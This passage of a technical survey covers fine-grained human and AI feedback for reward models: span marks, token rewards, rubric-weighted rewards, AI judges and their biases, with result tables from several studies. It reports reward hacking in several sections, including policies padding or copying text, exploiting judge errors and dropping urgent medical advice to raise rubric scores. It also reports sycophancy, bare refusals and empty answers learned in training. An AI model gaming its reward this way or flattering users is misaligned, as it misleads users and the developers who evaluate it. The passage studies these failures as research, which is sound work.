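| Training data and reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, whole-answer reward | 46.5% |
| Edited pairs, whole-answer reward | 51.2% |
| Edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6% |

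The edited pairs account for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained, and the extra 0.4 from token rewards is well within the uncertainty. Token rewards also halved reinforcement learning time, from four hours to two. Claude judged policies trained on a Claude model's edits, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for its own style.

### Marks from people, rewrites from a model

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in long answers and selected reasons from a list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gives a pair of answers for training that differ mainly in one passage.

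Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark passages in two answers and choose between them, 9 percent longer than to choose alone, so most of the effort apparently goes into reading the answers. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so a single comparison could yield about ten training pairs instead of one.

Four people compared answers from the trained models, and the researchers converted their verdicts to Elo ratings.

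| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every successive pair of rewrites | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over ordinary pairs corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The rewrites also gave the model better answers to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing where the faults are and how much from seeing them corrected. Training on pairs this similar can also be unstable. DPO sometimes broke down completely on the successive rewrites, and CH-Wang and colleagues used a related loss function instead.

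Larger spans have also been useful for training coding agents. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a team at Alibaba used human feedback to mark each of an agent's responses within a session as positive, neutral or negative. An agent fine-tuned on the sessions in the ordinary way, without these marks, solved 54.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. An agent trained to make positive responses more likely and negative ones less likely solved 59.8 percent. Leaving out the negative responses lowered the average score across three tests from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, so responses that displeased the user still contained things worth learning.

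### Inferring the important words from ordinary pairs

Many recent methods try to locate the important words without asking annotators for anything new. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, do this for DPO with noisy labels. Their method ranks every token in a training batch by the probability the policy gives it, then compares the two answers position by position. If F is a token's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight at position t is

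1.5 × exp( −0.3 × [ F(rejected token) − F(chosen token) ] ).

When the policy assigns a much higher probability to a rejected token than to the chosen one, the method treats this as a sign of a wrong label and gives the rejected token less weight. With these settings, weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0.

Zhu and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and trained two policies. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT. The corrected loss comes from *Provably Robust DPO*, and SamS selects which pairs to train on.

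| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Corrected loss | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| SamS | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

On Anthropic's harmlessness data with 40 percent of the labels reversed, PORT reached 65.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for the best other method tested. These results show resistance to reversed labels, but a reversed label is wrong about the whole pair, so they don't show that the weights identify the false sentence in an answer.

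The formula could even hinder the correction of a common misconception. Suppose the policy tends to generate the false claim that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. It may rank the false word in the rejected answer at 0.9 and the true word in the same position of the chosen answer at 0.3. The weight is then 1.25, compared with 1.80 if the ranks were reversed, so the position where the policy is wrong has less effect on training. The tokens at a given position may also be unrelated, since two answers rarely make the same points in the same order.

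DPO implies a reward for every token, based on how much training has changed the token's probability. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives more weight to tokens with a large implied reward, adjusted for how uncertain the original model was at that point. Earlier researchers had found that these rewards can be large for punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to measuring the rewards too early, since only about a third of the tokens in the top 20 percent at the start of training were still there at the end.

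Their method of inferring weights raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.8 to 50.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2 to 43.3 percent on Arena-Hard. But the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

Reward models can also learn to score unfinished answers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that ordinary reward models shown only the first half of each of two answers picked the better one 48 to 60 percent of the time. They had learned to give a meaningful score only at the last token. Nikulkov added penalties for scores that change sharply between neighboring tokens or differ from the final score. The largest model, trained on the same binary labels, then picked the better answer from the first halves 88.9 percent of the time. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score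 dropped sharply at the mistake.

These scores predict how good the finished answer will be, not whether the current sentence is right. Policies trained with Nikulkov's reward model were also no better than those trained with an ordinary one, although training used less memory and time.

### Do human marks still beat inferred ones?

Inferred token rewards are hard to check because nobody knows the true reward of a token. *RED* (2024) divides the reward for a whole answer among its tokens. Twenty people reviewed the results and judged 97 percent of them reasonable. This is a lenient test, since the reviewers might also have approved quite different divisions.

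Mathematics allows a stricter one, because each step of a solution is right or wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on step labels from three sources: people, an AI judge, and outcomes. For outcome labels, they had a model finish the solution eight times from each step and based the step's label on how often it reached the right answer. The table shows each reward model's score for finding the first error in a solution, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, and the accuracy of the answers it selected from eight attempts.

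| Source of step labels | Examples | Finding errors | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Outcomes | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. Outcome labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. Outcome labels did slightly better on best-of-eight, which counts only the final answer and so also credits solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. None of the three kinds of labels beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2 percent.

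The human labels covered different solutions from the other two, so the comparison isn't exact, and automatic labels have since improved. The researchers matched the judge's results with 40 percent of the data by keeping only the solutions where the judge and the outcomes agreed on where the error was. According to Nikulkov, the 72-billion-parameter model they released scores 78.3 at finding errors, while Nikulkov's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on final answers, scores 44.9. The difference in size accounts for some of that gap.

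In the closest available test, human marks worked better than marks inferred from outcomes, but careful AI marking may now be a substitute in mathematics. It is still unclear whether AI marking can replace human marking for ordinary chat answers. Zhu and colleagues compared PORT only with methods that weight or select whole pairs, and CH-Wang and colleagues haven't yet tried replacing their annotators with a language model. *Text2Grad* (2025) uses GPT-4o to mark the spans, which gives about 30 percent of tokens their own reward. This shows that a model can do the marking, but not that it marks as well as people.

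### Faults that have no location

Annotators can't highlight information that an answer leaves out. In the data that Wu and colleagues collected, 75 percent of answers omitted relevant information, and the researchers had to use comparisons of whole answers to teach the reward model about omissions. Consistency and tone also depend on how the parts of an answer fit together. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that correcting one passage at a time can produce intermediate versions that contradict themselves, and training may then favor a worse answer over the original.

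Annotators also rarely mark exactly the same words. Wu and colleagues found low agreement on where errors begin and end, so their reward models score fixed segments instead. Two annotators agreed 83 percent of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. About half of the parts had such an error, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66, compared with 0.45 for InstructGPT's pairwise labels. Fixed segments therefore recover much of the agreement but locate errors less precisely.

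CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement between annotators on exact spans, but argue that annotators who mark different faults may still accept each other's marks. That argument is reasonable when the marks are used only to show a model what to rewrite. The disagreement causes more trouble when a reward model treats unmarked text as correct, because every fault an annotator overlooks is then labeled correct.

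### More rewards to exploit

Frequent rewards also give a policy more ways to raise its score without improving the answer. With Wu and colleagues' weights, correcting the false sentence about the Moon raises the reward by 1.0, from −0.2 to 0.8, while adding two harmless sentences that both models reward raises it by 1.6. The relevance model limits such padding by penalizing text that doesn't help answer the question. The researchers removed one reward model at a time to see what the policy would do without it.

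| Reward models used | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factual model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages when trained without the relevance model, and gave direct answers with made-up claims when trained without the factual model. Even with all three reward models, the policy can exploit their mistakes. The factual model judged 77.8 percent of sentences correctly and often erred on those that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, which further encourages copying.

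When the rewards add up to a single score for the whole answer, as in the toxicity experiment, an extra sentence adds reward only if it raises that score. But if the score comes from a reward model that favors long answers, padding will still raise it.

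## Feedback on separate qualities and reasons

Annotators can rate an answer separately for completeness, tone, accuracy, safety and style, or explain in words why they chose it. Ratings can cover problems that annotators can't highlight, such as a missing fact or a cold tone. A binary label omits this information, so recording it could help a reward model tell quality apart from the features that accompany it.

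### What separate ratings can untangle

Suppose one answer gives the right dose of a medicine curtly, and another gives the wrong dose in a warm, reassuring tone. Some annotators choose the first and some the second, and the binary labels don't show what either group cared about. If annotators rate accuracy and tone separately, a developer can train a model to predict each rating and combine them:

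reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × tone.

A developer who thinks a kind tone shouldn't make up for a wrong dose can lower w₂ without collecting new labels.

Separate ratings reduce confounding when annotators mix several qualities in one verdict, but some confounding remains because the ratings don't help the network recognize those qualities. In the earlier example of length bias, annotators chose every answer for its accuracy, so asking them to judge accuracy alone would produce the same labels. A network that checks facts imperfectly would still learn the same bonus for length.

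People can also confuse the qualities even when they rate them separately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, which is a reason to ask about accuracy directly. But it found that how assertive an answer sounds also affects which errors annotators report. Suppose annotators overlook a wrong dose in 10 percent of hesitant answers and 40 percent of confident ones. An accuracy model trained on their ratings would learn to give a wrong answer four times the probability of being correct if it sounds confident.

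### A negative result with images

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detailed feedback improves reward models for image generators. The researchers used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had made from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score per image.

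The coarse reward model learned to predict the overall score directly. The fine-grained models first predicted up to twelve attributes, then estimated the overall score as a weighted sum of those predictions. Eight attributes described the image, including whether it was distorted, bright or funny. The other four described how well it matched the objects, actions, descriptions and relations in the prompt. The researchers used AI models to score the attributes and left collecting scores from people to future work.

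Collins and colleagues assumed that every attribute costs as much to label as an overall score. Scoring one image on twelve attributes would therefore cost as much as getting overall scores for twelve images. The coarse model, trained on overall scores, predicted held-out human scores better than the fine-grained model at any given budget. It also did better when both were trained on the same number of images, so the cost assumption doesn't explain the result.

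The assumption probably overstates how much time detailed feedback takes. When people later compared pairs of images, an overall judgment took 52.7 seconds on average, while judging all eight attributes took 186 seconds in total, about 3.5 times as long rather than eight times. The time per attribute varied widely, from 12.8 seconds for "funny" to 56.1 for "distorted".

The coarse model's advantage disappeared when the two kinds of model were used to select images. Collins and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring images from a newly generated set and asked people to compare them. People preferred the coarse model's selection 25.6 percent of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9 percent of the time, and were unsure 49.5 percent of the time. They were often less sure when asked about a single attribute, and for "funny" they were unsure 98.6 percent of the time.

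The researchers suggest several explanations. Averaging ratings given for different purposes may have made the target less clear. The AI's attribute scores may not match what people see. A weighted sum may be too simple, since a badly distorted image might be useless however bright it is. The chosen attributes may also have been the wrong ones.

They tested the last explanation with an artificial target. A decision tree labelled each image good or bad using three of the AI-scored attributes: whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes now beat the coarse model. Adding the other attributes made little difference, but a model trained only on those others did much worse. Detailed feedback helped when the developers knew which attributes mattered, but they rarely know this with real preferences.

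The coarse label in this experiment was the average of nine graded ratings, which contains far more information than one choice between two answers, so the experiment did not test binary labels. Both kinds of model used fixed representations of the images and prompts, and a model that could adapt them might have made better use of the attributes. Some evidence from text is more favorable to separate feedback. In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, annotators' choices were much easier to predict when they compared completeness alone than when they compared overall quality.

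One part of the result should also apply to text. A reward model that computes its score only from a fixed list of attributes can't reward anything the list leaves out. This makes it less accurate when the list omits something people care about, but it could also keep out a bias.

### A reward with readable weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a text reward model of this kind with a much longer list. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for its AI model Claude, a long document on how Claude should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. Their experiments used 89 of these items, mostly ones on which the sampled answers differed.

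If φ₁ to φ₈₉ are an answer's scores on these items, its reward is

r = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₈₉φ₈₉.

The researchers estimated the weights β from rankings. For each prompt, a language model read the full constitution and several answers, chose the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. They assumed that the chance of choosing an answer at each step is proportional to e^r. With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The training data are still choices, but each weight applies to a named behavior, so a developer can read and change it.

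Gaebler and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the answers, ranked them and was later fine-tuned on the highest-reward answers. Changing a weight usually had the intended effect. For example, raising the weights on helpfulness made the models more helpful, but also more willing to help with harmful requests.

### The weight on sycophancy

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's choices therefore favored sycophantic answers, all else being equal, even though it was given the constitution and explained each choice in two or three sentences. The fitted weight also depends on which other items are in the rubric, so the positive value may partly reflect a quality that often accompanies agreement. But an ordinary reward model would have learned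 the same preference without making it visible.

Praise can be deserved, so the AI judge scores sycophancy by rewriting the prompt without the user's opinion and getting a fresh answer from the model. It then scores how far the original verdict moved from the fresh one toward what the user wanted to hear. A second item scores movement in the opposite direction, for answers that contradict the user just to seem independent.

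The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

new reward = r − b × s × (sycophancy + contrariness).

Here b sets the strength of the penalty, and s is the standard deviation of the original reward across the answers. To test the penalty's effect, each model rated the same piece of writing from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for written arguments. With the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in the other public and commercial models tested. It didn't vanish, partly because the scoring was imprecise.

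A developer can also constrain the signs of the weights in advance, so that no undesirable behavior can earn a reward. If the rankings favor sycophancy, the constrained fit can at most set its weight to zero, which removes the incentive but adds no penalty. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their analyses with constrained weights and found similar results. The sycophancy test still included the penalty, so the smaller gap can't be credited to the constraint alone.

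### Keeping out a bias that the rubric can't express

Leaving information out of a rubric can block a bias. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They reversed a growing share of the preference labels to favor the stereotypical job for the person's apparent gender. The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but no item recorded which group benefited, so the weight on that item could penalize or reward different treatment but couldn't favor sending women to one job and men to the other.

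GPT-OSS policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the bias in the labels grew, and the effect carried over to movie recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric reward hardly changed. The results for Gemma and Qwen were similar. The rubric-trained policies held steady even without constraints on the signs, which suggests that the missing information protected them.

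The rubric model had an advantage in this comparison because its training data was cleaner, which may explain some of its stability. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job preferences, all exposed to the reversals, while the rubric model learned its weights from 200 of these preferences and about 600 rankings on other subjects that had no added bias.

All of these experiments chose the best answer from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model to imitate it, so the policy could not search for new answers that score well on the rubric without being good, as it can in reinforcement learning.

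### What the rubric leaves out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this search directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger AI models from different companies then evaluated the results.

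With an accurate training judge, medical answers improved by the rubric's standard. The three evaluators preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they compared them without it. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
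|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they check and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that reward avoiding something or require the judge to check that a claim is true. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second.

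It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong, long-winded or misleading. The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics. They also trained each version only once.

### How the criteria add up

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for one serious failure with several small successes. Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has 30 criteria of equal weight, and one of them is telling the user to call an ambulance. If an answer drops that instruction but adds two minor tips that are also in the rubric, its score rises by one thirtieth of the maximum. Developers can give the ambulance criterion a higher weight, but then they have to decide how many minor tips it is worth.

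*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. A policy could therefore raise its score by dropping the most important advice and adding a technical term.

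Reinforcement learning exploited this weakness. The table shows two scores for Qwen3-4B. Coverage measures how well its answers met detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they met separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the answer clearly told the user to seek emergency care.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
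| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters, and the reply failed both of the doctors' criteria. Cutting answers by 42 percent didn't improve appropriateness, so length wasn't the main problem. Changing the weights didn't prevent the decline either.

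When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if a whole group was met, the model recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. An answer then gets no credit for an easy tip if it misses the vital advice in the same group. ProRubric also adds to each group a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The resulting model still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness.

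Having the judge score the whole list at once, instead of item by item, recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss. In this case, the detailed criteria were useful for guiding a single verdict, but adding up a separate reward for each one was harmful.

These failures depend on the subject and the judge. The next table shows how often two AI judges, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum.

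| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

According to both judges, training made medical answers worse and writing better. On science, they gave almost opposite verdicts on the same pair of models, so a developer who used only one judge could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

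### Halo effects between ratings

Separate ratings add less information if they all reflect the same general impression. An annotator who likes a clear, friendly answer may rate it higher for accuracy too. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human ratings since 1920.

AI judges also show the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI models score student essays on several dimensions and measured how strongly the scores correlated across dimensions after controlling for each essay's overall quality. The typical correlation was 0.31 when a model scored all five dimensions of a Portuguese essay in one request, and 0.16 when it scored each dimension in a separate request. This comparison covered six of the cheaper models, and the halo effect shrank in five.

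Trained human graders may not do better. On one set of English essays, the typical AI judge had a halo correlation of 0.19, while the two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the typical AI judge had 0.37 and the human graders had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the human figures were much lower under a different statistical calibration. But a developer can make an AI judge consider each quality in isolation, whereas a person who has read the answer can't forget their first impression.

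Judging criteria separately keeps one impression from influencing every score, but the medical experiment suggests that adding up the separate scores can miss whether an answer works as a whole.

### Errors and bias in the AI judge

A rubric doesn't remove bias if the model that applies it is biased. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger evaluators on 82.9 percent of individual medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three evaluators.

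With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of false credit rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15 and 28 percent. Training steers the policy toward answers the weaker judge misjudges, even though that judge's error rate looks tolerable on ordinary answers. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning exploit errors in ordinary reward models in the same way.

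Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Each kind of mistake made up roughly a third of the cases. The judges wrote an explanation for every criterion they credited, so having to give reasons didn't prevent these mistakes.

A stronger judge reduces bias but doesn't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers to measure the judges' length bias, which was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the larger MiniMax models. But even a recent MiniMax model changed its verdict in 14.7 percent of cases when the two answers swapped places.

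Using several AI judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. As with human annotators, a majority vote can't correct an error that the whole panel shares.

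Checking an AI judge against people doesn't settle the matter either, since the result depends on which people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.43 to 0.61, but with those of five crowdworkers at only 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they weren't rating at random. They apparently applied a different standard, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI judge's did.

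Researchers have begun to develop defenses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to study when policies discover them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy doesn't train on a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts. Neither method would correct a judge that favors long answers on every criterion.

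### Feedback in words

Developers could also train on explanations instead of scores. Short written reasons helped in the earlier experiment on an agent's recorded behaviors, but they take extra work to collect. Some researchers have therefore tried to get verbal feedback from ordinary preference pairs.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that produces text instead of a number. The model learns to output the chosen answer whether its input is the rejected answer or the chosen one. The method then compares a policy's answer with the text the reward model would produce. Each token gets +1 until the first difference. After that, a token gets −1 if it differs from the reward model's prediction and 0 if it matches.

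Suppose an answer has eight tokens. The first five match, the sixth differs, the seventh matches and the eighth differs. Its total reward is 5 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 3. The policy can use either this total or the separate token rewards.

The researchers tested the method on summaries of conversations and on prompts that invite harmful answers. The chosen summary was longer in 61 percent of the summary pairs, so an ordinary reward model could learn to favor length. On the harmful prompts, ordinary training often taught the policy to refuse without offering anything useful. The table shows results for token rewards. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often the answers were safer than those of the starting model.

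| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary reward model | Text-producing reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary length, Gemma 2B | 147 | 162 | 149 |
| Summary length, Llama-2 7B | 147 | 164 | 145 |
| Helpfulness, Gemma 2B | −3.45 | −9.57 | −4.14 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-2 7B | −2.65 | −12.23 | −4.03 |
| Safety win rate, Gemma 2B | 50% | 59% | 88% |
| Safety win rate, Llama-2 7B | 50% | 60% | 81% |

Across these two tasks and a third, summarizing online posts, GPT-4 chose the new method's outputs over those of ordinary reinforcement learning 76.9 percent of the time on average. On news articles, which were not in the reward model's training data, it chose the new method's outputs about 70 percent of the time.

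Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer feedback in language. The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation for the shorter summaries. Once an answer departs from the model's text, no later token can score above zero, so padding can't raise the reward. When the researchers used only the negative scores, the policy often learned to write nothing, doing so 68.5 percent of the time with Gemma and 86 percent with Llama-2. Rewarding matching tokens prevented this.

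The method also uses only the chosen and rejected answers, with no record of why one was better. If annotators had preferred a sycophantic answer, the reward model would learn to rewrite truthful answers as sycophantic ones. The results show that developers can get more than a single number per answer from the text of existing pairs, but they don't show that explanations correct a bias in the choices.

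Asking an AI judge for its reasons may not reveal why it prefers an answer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores on separate criteria explained 74 percent of the variation in its overall verdicts, while the figure for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was only 10 percent. A reward model trained on the DeepSeek judge's criterion scores would learn little about what determined that judge's verdicts.
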